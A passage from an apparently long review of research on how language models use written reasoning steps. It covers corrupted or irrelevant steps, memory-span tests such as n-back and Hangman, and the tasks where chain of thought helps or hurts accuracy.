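The network seemed to use the dots differently from written steps. On the systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same layer order as when the model answered directly, but spread over many positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Brauer and colleagues base this comparison on averaged pictures from a single task and do not claim that the two computations are fundamentally different. The comparison fits the theory that dots add only parallel computation.

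### Wrong reasoning in the worked examples

Researchers can also alter the examples in a few-shot prompt and let the model write its own steps. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) did this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, mainly with a version of GPT-3. One problem is to find how many chocolates Leah and her sister have left if they start with 32 and 42 and eat 35. Their invalid solution subtracts 32 from 42 to get the sister's 10 extra chocolates, adds the 35 eaten to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the correct answer, 39.

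Prompts whose examples contained invalid reasoning kept 80 to 90% of the performance of prompts with valid examples, and the model still wrote coherent steps for the new problems. Accuracy fell much further when the steps in the examples had little to do with the question or were in the wrong order.

The researchers changed only the examples. When the model solved a new problem, it wrote its own numbers and could still use them as memory, so the result doesn't show that the content of a chain of thought is irrelevant, although it is sometimes taken to. It suggests that the examples mainly show what a solution should look like, and that GPT-3 already knew enough arithmetic to fill in the rest. This fits Kojima and colleagues' finding that the model needed no examples to write useful steps.

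Models' tolerance for errors has limits. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) review later work in which noisy reasoning in the examples could increase a model's errors.

### Training on steps from another problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find paths through mazes, using steps that had nothing to do with the maze being solved. In the ordinary training data, each maze came with a record of a standard search algorithm, A*, exploring it square by square, followed by the path. For a second set of models, the researchers swapped the records between mazes, so each maze kept its own correct path but had another maze's search record.

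Training on correct records worked better than training on paths alone, but training on swapped records worked about as well as training on correct ones. With either kind of record, models solved roughly half of the new mazes of the type they had trained on. Models trained on swapped records did better on some other types of maze. Even models trained on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid search and then found the right path.

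A record of the wrong maze can't store useful intermediate results about the right one, so the swapped records must have helped in some other way. They may have given the network extra positions to compute with, or improved what it learned during training. The models also wrote the path one move at a time and could read back earlier moves when choosing the next, so they never had to produce a whole solution in one forward pass. And they were trained on irrelevant records from the start. A model that has learned to rely on correct steps may react very differently if those steps are replaced with nonsense.

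### Cutting and corrupting a model's own steps

Lanham and colleagues altered reasoning steps that a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model had written itself for eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut off the reasoning after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately. In another, they had a language model put a mistake into one sentence, then had the original model continue from there.

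The effect depended heavily on the task. Removing the reasoning changed fewer than 10% of the answers on three of the eight sets, but more than 60% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Adding mistakes to the steps also had a much greater effect on AQuA than on easy science questions. The model evidently used its steps for some problems, while for others its answer was fixed before it wrote them. On most tasks, larger models depended less on the steps than smaller ones, presumably because they could answer more questions without them.

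Reasoning models write much longer chains, and a single mistake seldom misleads them. Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition problems that all nine could solve. They stopped each model at one of five points in its reasoning, altered the text and let it continue. One of the problems asks for a two-digit number N that, with a 5 in front, becomes 12 less than nine times N. At some point in the reasoning, the researchers might insert:

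- a wrong next step or a made-up mathematical fact
- random characters that made the last step unreadable
- a paragraph from Wikipedia, for instance about slavery and the US Constitution
- the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic

The models usually still found the right answer, 64 in this example. They often wrote "Wait" and returned to the problem, which made their reasoning longer. After a Wikipedia paragraph, QwQ-32B, one of the larger models, produced reasoning more than two and a half times as long on average. The smallest model recovered least often.

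A model that recovers in this way may still be relying on the text. The question and most of the earlier steps were still there, so the model could work out a lost or altered result again. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) likewise found that altering a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributed this to redundancy in the reasoning.

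Paraphrasing the steps lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though it kept their meaning. Von Recum and colleagues had another model rewrite all the steps so far in different words. Several models then wrote about 60% less and made more mistakes. The rewriting had removed many expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", and the models continued in the more confident style. The steps still contained the same results, so this is an effect of format.

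### Following one changed number to the answer

The most direct test of storage uses steps with few duplicates, so that changing a number has to affect what follows. When Zhu and colleagues altered a carry in long multiplication, the model gave the corresponding wrong product. They repeated the test on a second task, finding the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. The model writes a table with the best total for each square. If a square contains 61, and the best totals above it and to its left are 20 and 56, the model writes 56 + 61 = 117.

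Zhu and colleagues replaced one entry in the table with a random number, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. If the model uses the table, it should build on the new number, and most of the time it did. Its final answer matched the one predicted from the new number more often than in multiplication, where the model sometimes took shortcuts that bypassed the altered value. However, this comparison may overstate how much the model relied on the table in the grid task, because the correct answer can stay the same if the changed entry isn't on the best path. In those cases, a model that ignored the change would also pass.

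They also tested whether the stored results have to be words or digits. For each small multiplication in the working, the model produced a single vector encoding the digit and the carry, then read it back as input. Accuracy on multiplication hardly changed, except on one grid size, where it fell by nine points. When the researchers made each vector cover two squares of a larger grid, the model could no longer work out the larger totals. Intermediate results can apparently take different forms as long as the model can read them back, but the computation between one stored result and the next can't be too long.

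### Storage, extra computation and format

The edited numbers are the strongest evidence that written steps work as storage. The model continued from the false value, as it would from 15 in Mia's problem. Extra computation or format would not explain this. However, the model was small, and the researchers had trained it on fixed procedures. Lanham and colleagues' results on AQuA suggest that steps in ordinary language can matter in a similar way, but they are less specific evidence for storage because removing text also removes forward passes.

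The filler experiments support the view that written steps help by allowing extra computation, most clearly in the model that Pfau and colleagues trained and the two that Brauer and colleagues examined. They aren't evidence against a role for memory in general, because the transplants show that the network stores intermediate results at the dots. Filler gives the model working space but no readable notes, and it helped Opus 4.5 far less than written steps did.

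Experiments with invalid worked examples and paraphrased reasoning show only that format matters, because in both the model could still store correct results in its own text. The maze experiments rule out storage as the reason the swapped records helped, but the benefit could have come from either extra computation or an effect of training.

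## Memory-span tests borrowed from psychology

The edited numbers in long multiplication show that a model can use its text as storage, but not how much it can hold or how reliably. Psychologists measure both in people with short standard tasks, which researchers have also given to language models since 2023. Scores have risen so much that the results from 2023 and 2024 are out of date, though the arguments about what they meant still matter.

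### The n-back task

In the n-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. In the sequence K, T, K, B, T, the only match in the 2-back version is the third letter, which repeats the first, and the only match in the 3-back version is the fifth, which repeats the second. The person has to remember the last n letters in order and drop the oldest whenever a new one appears. Most people's performance drops sharply at n = 3.

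Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the task to GPT-3.5, sending one letter per message. For each n from 1 to 3 they used 50 sequences of 24 letters, each with 8 matches. Their main measure was d′, which psychologists use because it takes false alarms into account:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches the model reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matching letters it reports as matches. Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A model that guesses scores 0, and one with 60% hits and 23% false alarms scores about 1.

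Gong and colleagues took a d′ of about 1 as the limit of working memory. GPT-3.5 fell to that level at 3-back, and they concluded that its limit was "strikingly similar" to the human one, perhaps because of the model's architecture. But GPT-4, which is also a transformer, did far better. They didn't test it beyond 3-back because of the cost, so they didn't find its limit.

Asking the model to think step by step made little difference at n = 3. In an earlier version, *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023), d′ was barely above 1 without the reasoning and not significantly above 1 with it. However, the prompt told the model to answer before giving its reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to help with the current letter, although the model could read it when judging later ones.

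*Working Memory Identifies Reasoning Limits in Language Models* (Zhang, Jian and colleagues, 2024) compared models of very different sizes with eight graduate students. Its version of the test used positions on a grid instead of letters. On a 4 × 4 grid, the students' average d′ was between 3.39 and 4.05, depending on n.

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 (350 million parameters) | 0.80 | 1.89 | 1.08 |
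| text-davinci-002 (175 billion) | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.18 | 2.40 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4 | 3.85 | 3.04 | 2.16 |

The best models came close to the students at n = 1 but fell behind as n grew. The weak models' scores make no sense as measures of memory. The smallest model beat GPT-3.5 on 2-back, but Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly copied the format of the examples in the prompt. Another small model scored 0.01 on 1-back and 2.19 on 2-back on a 7 × 7 grid, although anyone who can remember two steps back can also remember one step back.

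Zhang and colleagues tested prompting strategies on 23 reasoning tasks rather than on n-back. In one task, three people repeatedly swap colored balls. The team rewrote the worked examples so that each swap named the color next to the person, as in "Claire (pink) - Alice (yellow)". With these examples, text-davinci-002 got 96.4% right, far more than with ordinary written steps. Recchia's "look" actions had a similar effect on long division, since both methods put the symbols a step needs next to where the model will use them. The gain may not carry over to other tasks, because the researchers designed the new examples after studying the models' mistakes on these tasks.

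### A different task from the one in the instructions

A low n-back score may mean that the model misunderstood the instructions. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) tested this by having models name the two letters they were comparing before giving a judgment, as in "k and a are different". This showed which earlier letter the model had picked. The table shows how often the model picked the right letter.

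| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Qwen was told to compare each letter with the one two places back, but it almost always compared it with the one just before, which is the 1-back task. Gemma began correctly but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through the sequence. It drifted more when Hu and Lewis filled its earlier replies with 1-back answers, much as early errors lead to more errors in a long calculation.

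Making the task clearer had mixed results. Hu and Lewis gave the models short practice rounds with corrections, as experimenters do with people. In ten attempts, Qwen never got two rounds in a row right, and Llama's 3-back score fell from 93% to 62%. Llama did better with examples that worked up from 1-back to the level of the test, which raised its share of correct letters on 10-back from 57% to 72%.

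Even the weakest models did better when they wrote out the current letter and each of the last n letters before comparing them. They could then copy most of the list from their previous reply instead of counting back through the conversation. Hu and Lewis regard this as a different task, since people would not have time to recite the letters. Still, the result shows that writing out steps before the answer can help models on this test.

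The letters stay in the context window throughout an n-back test, so a model that fails has picked the wrong letter or is following the wrong rule. Storage at least partly limits human performance, but a similar score in a model doesn't imply a similar limit.

By 2026 these tests had become too easy for the leading models. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks, including n-back, to 50 people and nine models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models were nearly perfect on all ten. They repeated lists of up to 20 digits without error, while the people averaged 6.88 digits.

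Wang and colleagues wanted models that forget as people do, so that developers could use them in place of students. Telling a model to imitate a person with a limited memory usually had little effect. Scores came closer to people's when the model had to summarize the material in four slots and answer from those alone, but its mistakes still differed from theirs. When people got a list of digits wrong, their answer had the right length 55% of the time. Models told to imitate people got the length right in 87% of their wrong answers and typically changed a digit or two in the middle, while models with four slots often cut the list short.

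### A number the model has not written down

People can also keep something in mind without saying it. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, argue that n-back can't test this in a model, because the letters are in the text it reads. They asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After a standard reply saying the model had done so, they asked it whether the number was, for example, 4. They asked about each number in 200 separate conversations.

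If a model picks a number and sticks to it, the rates at which it says yes to the ten numbers must add up to 1. For instance, a model that picks 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the rest has a rate of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 3. Seven of the 17 models never said yes to any number. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, close to 1, but its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and almost zero when it was 1 to 40.

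Huang and colleagues conclude that models have no memory for things they have not written. The key-value cache complicates this conclusion, because the vectors stored for "I've thought of a number" could encode a 7, just as Brauer and colleagues found numbers stored at rows of dots. Since the same text always produces the same cache, a model that encoded a number this way would encode the same one every time. If that number were 7, its answer would be yes to 7 and no to everything else in every conversation, giving a total of exactly 1. The architecture therefore allows a model to pass this test, though most of the models failed it. The cache can't hold a secret that varies at random between identical conversations, because the random choice enters only when the software picks a token.

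Another of their tests is weaker evidence because GPT-4o usually failed it even when it had nothing to remember silently. The model had to think of one of 60 objects and answer up to 250 questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. It answered them all without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. This rose only to 27.5% when the researchers named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings by properties such as size and weight.

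Their third test is a magic trick. The model must think of four numbers, then duplicate, rearrange and discard them as instructed. If it does this correctly, the last number left equals one it set aside earlier. DeepSeek-V3 gave two matching numbers in 2.7% of trials when it answered directly and in 32% when it reasoned step by step. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, always succeeded. Writing out the steps lets the model put actual numbers in the text and move them around.

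### Agents with private notes

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, studied what happens when a reasoning model hosts a game of Hangman. The model has to choose a word, keep it secret and say where each guessed letter occurs. It can write the word in its hidden reasoning, but many chat systems delete that reasoning after each reply.

They prove that a model that sees only the public conversation can't guarantee both a secret word and consistent answers. Suppose two words, "cat" and "car", both fit the game so far. If the player guesses T, the right reply depends on which is the secret word, but the model has the same information in either case. The proof assumes that either word could be the secret. It doesn't rule out a model that always settles on the same word after the same opening, and the cache could carry that word.

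In practice, the models failed to do this. Baldelli and colleagues played 50 games with each of four open models. After four turns, they split the conversation into several copies. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked about five words that fit the game so far, checking whether each was the secret word. The model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed.

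| What the model could read | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Private notes, updated when it chose | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
| Private notes, updated every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The notes stay outside the public conversation, and the software puts them back into the prompt at each turn. The notes usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full reasoning. Four existing memory systems, which were built to store and search what was said in past conversations, scored between 0% and 14% because nobody had said the secret word.

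Notes did not always solve the problem. When the models played a patient with a hidden illness, GPT-OSS 120B reached 96% with notes updated every turn, but Qwen3 32B reached only 18% and often gave the illness away.

The researchers also saw late-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude fail at Hangman. Systems that keep their reasoning from earlier turns, as most newer Claude models do, may perform better.

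### Old values that get in the way

Psychologists call it proactive interference when older memories make newer ones harder to recall. For example, someone who has parked in the same garage all week has more trouble remembering today's spot. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested language models for this by giving them a stream of updates and asking for the latest value. If a patient's record listed a blood pressure of 120, then 128, then 125, the correct answer would be 125. The test itself used 46 categories of words, with 3 to 400 updates for each.

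Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates, so it dropped about as much from 10 to 20 updates as from 100 to 200. At first the models tended to give a value from just before the latest one. With more updates they gave much older values, and eventually words that had never appeared. Larger models stayed accurate through more updates, but a longer context window made no significant difference.

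More updates also make the text longer, which could itself explain the decline. To check this, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and changed only how many categories the model had to track. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two categories but got less than 5% right with all 46. Input length alone can't explain that drop, since it didn't change, though tracking more categories also meant writing a longer answer.

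In earlier experiments with people, old items hurt recall, but beyond a certain number, adding more did little further harm. One explanation is that people actively detach outdated information from its cue. People can also disregard earlier items when told to. But when Wang and Sun told the models that most of the earlier updates were out of date, it barely helped.

These figures are from mid-2025, and current models may resist interference better. One task that Wang and colleagues used in 2026 also involves outdated values. The model reads that Alice lives in New York and later that she has moved to Boston, then must say where she lives. The models answered almost perfectly, but questions come after every two statements, and the task is probably much easier than one with hundreds of old values per category.

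### How the context window compares with working memory

| | Working memory in people | Context window |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | About four chunks, or about seven digits | Up to a million tokens |
| Decay | Seconds, unless the person rehearses | None while the text stays in the window |
| Interference | Old items hurt recall, up to a point | Accuracy kept falling in models from 2025 |
| Manipulation | Part of the same system | Done by the network, not by the text |
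| What stays | Depends largely on attention | Everything, unless software or the model removes it |

Human working memory and a model's chain of thought are most alike in function. Both hold intermediate results that a later step needs, and in both, similar older items can interfere with recall of the right one. A person who recites letters under her breath and a model that writes them out use much the same strategy.

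The analogy with human working memory fails on capacity and decay, so interference also means something different for a model. A person may have forgotten the old blood pressure reading, while the model still has every reading in its context and has to select the right one each time. Wang and Sun suggest measuring a model's working memory by how well it resists interference, not by the length of its context window. This measure is closer to the human concept, which includes control of attention, but it measures how well the network uses the text rather than how much the text can hold.

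People and chat systems differ most clearly in who decides what to keep. People select what to hold in mind as they work, though not always well. An ordinary chat system keeps the whole conversation, and its developer decides whether the hidden reasoning stays too. In the Hangman games, the models did better when a program made them update their notes every turn than when they could choose when to update them. Qwen3 32B scored 92% with the forced updates and 12% without them.

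## Results across many kinds of task: where step-by-step reasoning helps and where it hurts

Most of the tasks so far involve numbers, letters or other symbols that a model can write down exactly, but people also ask language models about law, everyday life or the contents of a photograph. If written steps help mainly by holding intermediate results, they should help less with questions that don't involve any. They might even hurt on some tasks, since psychologists have found that people do worse on several kinds of task when they put their thoughts into words.

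### Gains by type of task

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences for experiments that compared step-by-step prompts with direct answering. They found 1,218 such comparisons in 110 papers and averaged the results by type of task.

| Type of task | Average gain from written steps |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 points |
| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logic | 6.9 points |
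| All other types | 0.7 points |

Symbolic tasks are ones that a computer program could solve, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network. The other types include reading comprehension, general knowledge and common sense. One commonsense question asks which part of a river would fill an upright cup when it isn't raining. You can reach the answer, a waterfall, without calculating anything.

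The researchers don't count the 0.7-point gain as a success for written steps. A fair test would give the model that answers directly the same amount of computation, for instance by combining its answers to several prompts. Some of the larger gains outside mathematics and logic also came from tasks with a symbolic part. In one set of morality questions, for example, the model has to judge two separate situations, then combine the two verdicts to pick the correct option.

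Their own experiments, with 14 models and 20 sets of questions, showed the same division. Thirteen of the sets tested knowledge, common sense or informal reasoning. Written steps brought a statistically significant gain in 59 of the 182 combinations of model and question set in this group. StrategyQA, whose questions were designed to need several steps, accounted for 10 of these gains, and a collection of puzzles that includes murder mysteries accounted for 6. But writing out the steps brought no overall gain on MuSiQue, where a model also needs several steps to connect facts and reach a short answer.

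Another 26 of the 59 gains were on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU came from cases in which the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. In the remaining cases, models were almost equally accurate with and without written steps, which suggests that the steps did little to help them recall knowledge.

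An equals sign is a crude test for whether a question is mathematical, and it partly depends on what the model writes. A question about interest payments counts as mathematical if the model sets up an equation, but perhaps not if it answers in prose. The result shows that the gains went along with calculation, but some questions in the first group may not have required any.

### A plan and a calculator

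Solving a word problem involves planning (working out what to calculate) and execution (calculating it). In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people at an event, and Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40.

Sprague and colleagues tested which part of solving a problem benefits from written steps by having models write the plan as a short Python program. The model then either gave the answer at once, worked through the program step by step, or left the program for a computer to run. For logic puzzles, the plan was a list of formal statements, and the external solver was Z3, which can test whether such statements are consistent with one another.

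To do well, models generally had to write out the execution as well as have a plan, especially on problems with a lot of mathematics. Having a plan did not account for most of the gain. This fits the idea of text as a workspace, because during execution a model has to carry a result from one operation to the next.

But on the tasks where written steps help most, the external program did better in most cases. The researchers call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such programs. For questions like the one about the river, no such program exists, and written steps don't help much either.

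### Strings, faces and license plates

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks on which written steps do harm. They adapted for language models six kinds of task from psychology that people do worse when they think in words. Writing out steps also made models do worse on three of the six.

In artificial-grammar learning, a person studies strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judges whether new strings follow them too. A very simple grammar might require a T, then any number of Ps, then an S or X, so TPPS and TX would be valid but TPVS would not. People can often tell the strings apart without being able to explain how, and in an earlier experiment, those who had to explain did worse. The researchers generated 100 grammars and gave the models 15 examples from each. Half of the 4,400 new strings were valid, and the other half had one wrong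 letter.

The face task tests for verbal overshadowing, an effect in which people become worse at recognizing a face after describing it in words. The models saw a computer-generated face and had to find the same person among five others. All the faces in a problem matched the same description of race, gender, age group, eye color and hair, so the description could not identify the right one.

| Model | Strings, direct | Strings, with steps | Faces, direct | Faces, with steps |
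|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the strings and 20% on the faces. Eight models were tested on the strings with and without step-by-step reasoning. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get worse with it, and it was still less accurate than Claude 3 Opus without steps. On the faces, all six models lost accuracy when they reasoned step by step, though one model's loss was small enough to be due to chance.

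Liu and colleagues report their largest drop for the strings, 36.3 points, between GPT-4o (94.0%) and o1-preview (57.7%) on a subset of them. This drop is also the least reliable, because they could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning and used a different model, GPT-4o, as a substitute. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) shows how misleading such a comparison can be. It measured an aspect of conversational style in 11 models with their reasoning switched on and off. None got significantly worse with reasoning and three got better, but comparisons between separately trained models seemed to show large losses. GPT-4o's drop of 23.1 points is better evidence, since only the prompt changed.

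The third task was to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label for eight of them, three features were irrelevant, and the license plate identified each vehicle. The model went through the list for up to 15 rounds, with feedback after each guess. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to label every vehicle correctly when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, the average rose from 2.3 to 6.4 rounds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus.

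When it reasoned step by step, GPT-4o got stuck at about eight correct vehicles out of ten, the number that the simple rule covers. The correct labels were in its context window, so storage was not the problem. Writing out the reasoning apparently led the model to look for a general rule, as explaining does in people. When the prompt firmly told it to match license plates, step-by-step reasoning no longer put it at a disadvantage. GPT-4o received feedback on all its mistakes but usually kept the strategy that caused them, which is a failure of control in Nelson and Narens's sense.

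Liu and colleagues attribute the harm in these three tasks to limits that people and models share because both reason in language. Words are bad at capturing fine visual detail or complicated statistical patterns, and explanations favor broad, simple rules. The steering prompt supports this account for the vehicle task. The account is less certain for the string task, where a prompt that pointed the model towards more suitable methods improved accuracy but left it far below that of direct answers.

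### Three tasks where models and people differed

People become worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other when they have to explain how both could be true. For example, "if it rains, the match is always off" contradicts "it is raining, but the match is not off". On one set of such pairs, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 55.6% to 81.6%, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. The people in the original experiment had no training in logic, whereas language models' training data includes a great deal about it.

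Another task shows two glasses of different widths, one containing water, and the goal is to judge how full the other must be for the water to reach both rims at the same angle of tilt. People do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason in words. Five models scored between 31% and 42% on a multiple-choice version, with no significant difference between answering directly and writing out steps first. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning in words doesn't replace a better method for models, because they have no experience of movement to draw on.

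The last task was to choose the best of four apartments. In the original study, people saw 48 statements about the apartments for four seconds each, and chose better after a distraction than after careful thought. The models had more than six times as many statements, but could reread them all in the context window, which removes a limit of human working memory. Writing out the steps also let them add up the pros and cons. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 50% to 62% when the best apartment was slightly better than the next, and from 81% to 95% when it was much better.

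The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, that they changed the tasks too much when adapting them. A model that had to choose an apartment from its memory of the statements might do worse after reasoning, as people did.

They also compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues. None of 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier results had as large an average loss of accuracy. Human weaknesses therefore seem a useful guide to where models might lose accuracy. But the test probably overstates the certainty, because the 50 results come from only six kinds of task and so are not independent.

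### Switching reasoning on and off

Many newer models have a setting that turns reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Comparing the two settings is cleaner than comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o, but a model with reasoning turned off doesn't always answer directly. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) counted 113 tokens of reflective language in Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of MATH problems with reasoning turned off. An older Qwen model with no reasoning mode produced none. Such comparisons may therefore underestimate how much written steps help.

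Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, compared models with and without reasoning on seven benchmarks, using 151 sets of results. They wanted to know when the extra tokens are worth paying for, so they divided the gain in accuracy by the increase in tokens:

score = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (tokens with reasoning / tokens without)

A gain of 5 percentage points for five times as many tokens scores 1, which they treat as breaking even. A gain of 3 points for ten times as many tokens scores 0.3. A low positive score therefore means that reasoning still improves the answers, but only a little for the extra tokens it uses.

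The average score was above 1 on AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and IFBench (following precise instructions). It was low on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The difficulty of the tasks didn't explain the difference. Wani and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps when each step limits what the next can be, and that more reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

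This largely confirms the 2024 division with models released up to the spring of 2026. The IFBench result extends it beyond mathematics and formal logic to following several instructions at once. But the grouping is partly a matter of interpretation, because the researchers first list IFBench as a separate type of task and later include it among the sequential ones. Some of their pairs also have different weights. The two versions of a closed model may differ in ways other than reasoning, and the researchers compared Gemini models with the best non-reasoning model from any company.

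On OptimalThinkingBench, a 2025 benchmark that *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarizes, reasoning generally helped with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategy games. In another 72 domains, many of them involving simple factual questions, reasoning brought little or no gain and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Reasoning also doesn't always help where one might expect it to. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models judge sources, including some with impossible statistics. Three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B treated these almost the same as sources with valid statistics, whether reasoning was on or off. Written steps make it easier to check a statistic, but the model first has to identify it as something to check.

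### Pictures

Visual perception is the clearest case where newer models still gain little from reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees several coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

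Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the two largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so visual errors are more common than the mix of questions alone would suggest. When Kelly and colleagues let models reason for longer, accuracy improved far less on visual tasks than on text and symbols.

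A likely reason is that the model can only reason about what it has already extracted from the image. If it has registered four mugs instead of five, writing "mug 1, mug 2, mug 3, mug 4" preserves the mistake. Similarly, *TuringSpace* (2026), which tests models on interactive visual puzzles, found that misreading the image caused 57.1% of failures and faulty reasoning 35.5%. Even on puzzles that require mentally rotating, folding or cutting an object, misreading caused 35 of 63 failures. Models did not correct the misreading when they saw the results of their actions on the screen.

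*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested models on intuitive judgments about images that don't call for step-by-step reasoning. Letting the models crop and enlarge the images did not eliminate their failures, so some of the difficulty seems to lie in interpreting what is visible.

These results support only part of the 2024 finding on faces. Written steps still help relatively little with visual perception, but Kelly and colleagues found a small benefit where Liu and colleagues found a loss. That loss may have been specific to models of that time. The same may be true of the harm found in the string and vehicle tasks, since that evidence also comes from models released in 2024.

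### Four causes of harm

When a model does worse with written steps, the reason may lie in the task, the steps or only the way researchers score the answer. At least four causes are possible, and they produce different evidence.

| Cause | What a researcher would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Words can't capture the relevant information | Accuracy falls even if the steps are short and free of obvious errors |
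| Errors accumulate | A wrong step comes before the wrong answer, and solutions with more steps fail more often |
| The output format breaks | The answer is missing or unreadable to the scoring software |
| The reasoning goes on too long | The model reaches the right answer and then abandons it |

The face task is the best example of harm from verbalizing. A model may correctly describe a face as that of a young woman with brown eyes and long black hair, but the same description fits the other candidates. The vehicle task is a weaker example, because a license plate is easy to put into words. In that task, the steps were readable and often sensible, but they followed the wrong strategy.

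Step-by-step reasoning can hurt because errors accumulate, as Hendrycks and colleagues suspected was happening on MATH in 2021. If each step is right with probability p, and any mistake makes the answer wrong, a solution with n steps is right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step solution is right only 61% of the time. Written steps would then hurt a model that could get more than 61% right by answering directly, but on most multi-step problems direct answers are much worse than that. The formula also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, but the reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested usually recovered from errors inserted into their steps. Accumulating errors therefore probably matter less now than they did in 2021, at least for problems that the model can solve anyway.

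### Better reasoning in a broken format

Formatting errors are the cause of failure most easily mistaken for bad reasoning. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on increasingly difficult questions about 100 simulated houses whose contents were described in words. Some questions required the model to change its viewpoint, for example by working out where things are after a turn. For the hardest tasks, the model had to write out a map of the objects and their relations in JSON, a format for programs to read, in which one missing bracket can make the whole output invalid.

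The table shows how step-by-step prompts changed the scores of six of the models in English, in percentage points.

| Model | Change of viewpoint | Map in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +32.4 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | +23.8 | −19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +14.2 | −7.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | −21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −14.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −15.6 | +1.1 |

With step-by-step prompts, Qwen3.5-Flash gained almost 24 points on one kind of spatial task and lost almost 20 on the other. The prompts also made 11 of the 13 models produce valid JSON less often, and Mistral 7B's rate fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. Pan and colleagues explain that the written reasoning and the map had to share a limited number of tokens. DeepSeek was one of the two models that produced valid JSON slightly more often, and its map scores also rose.

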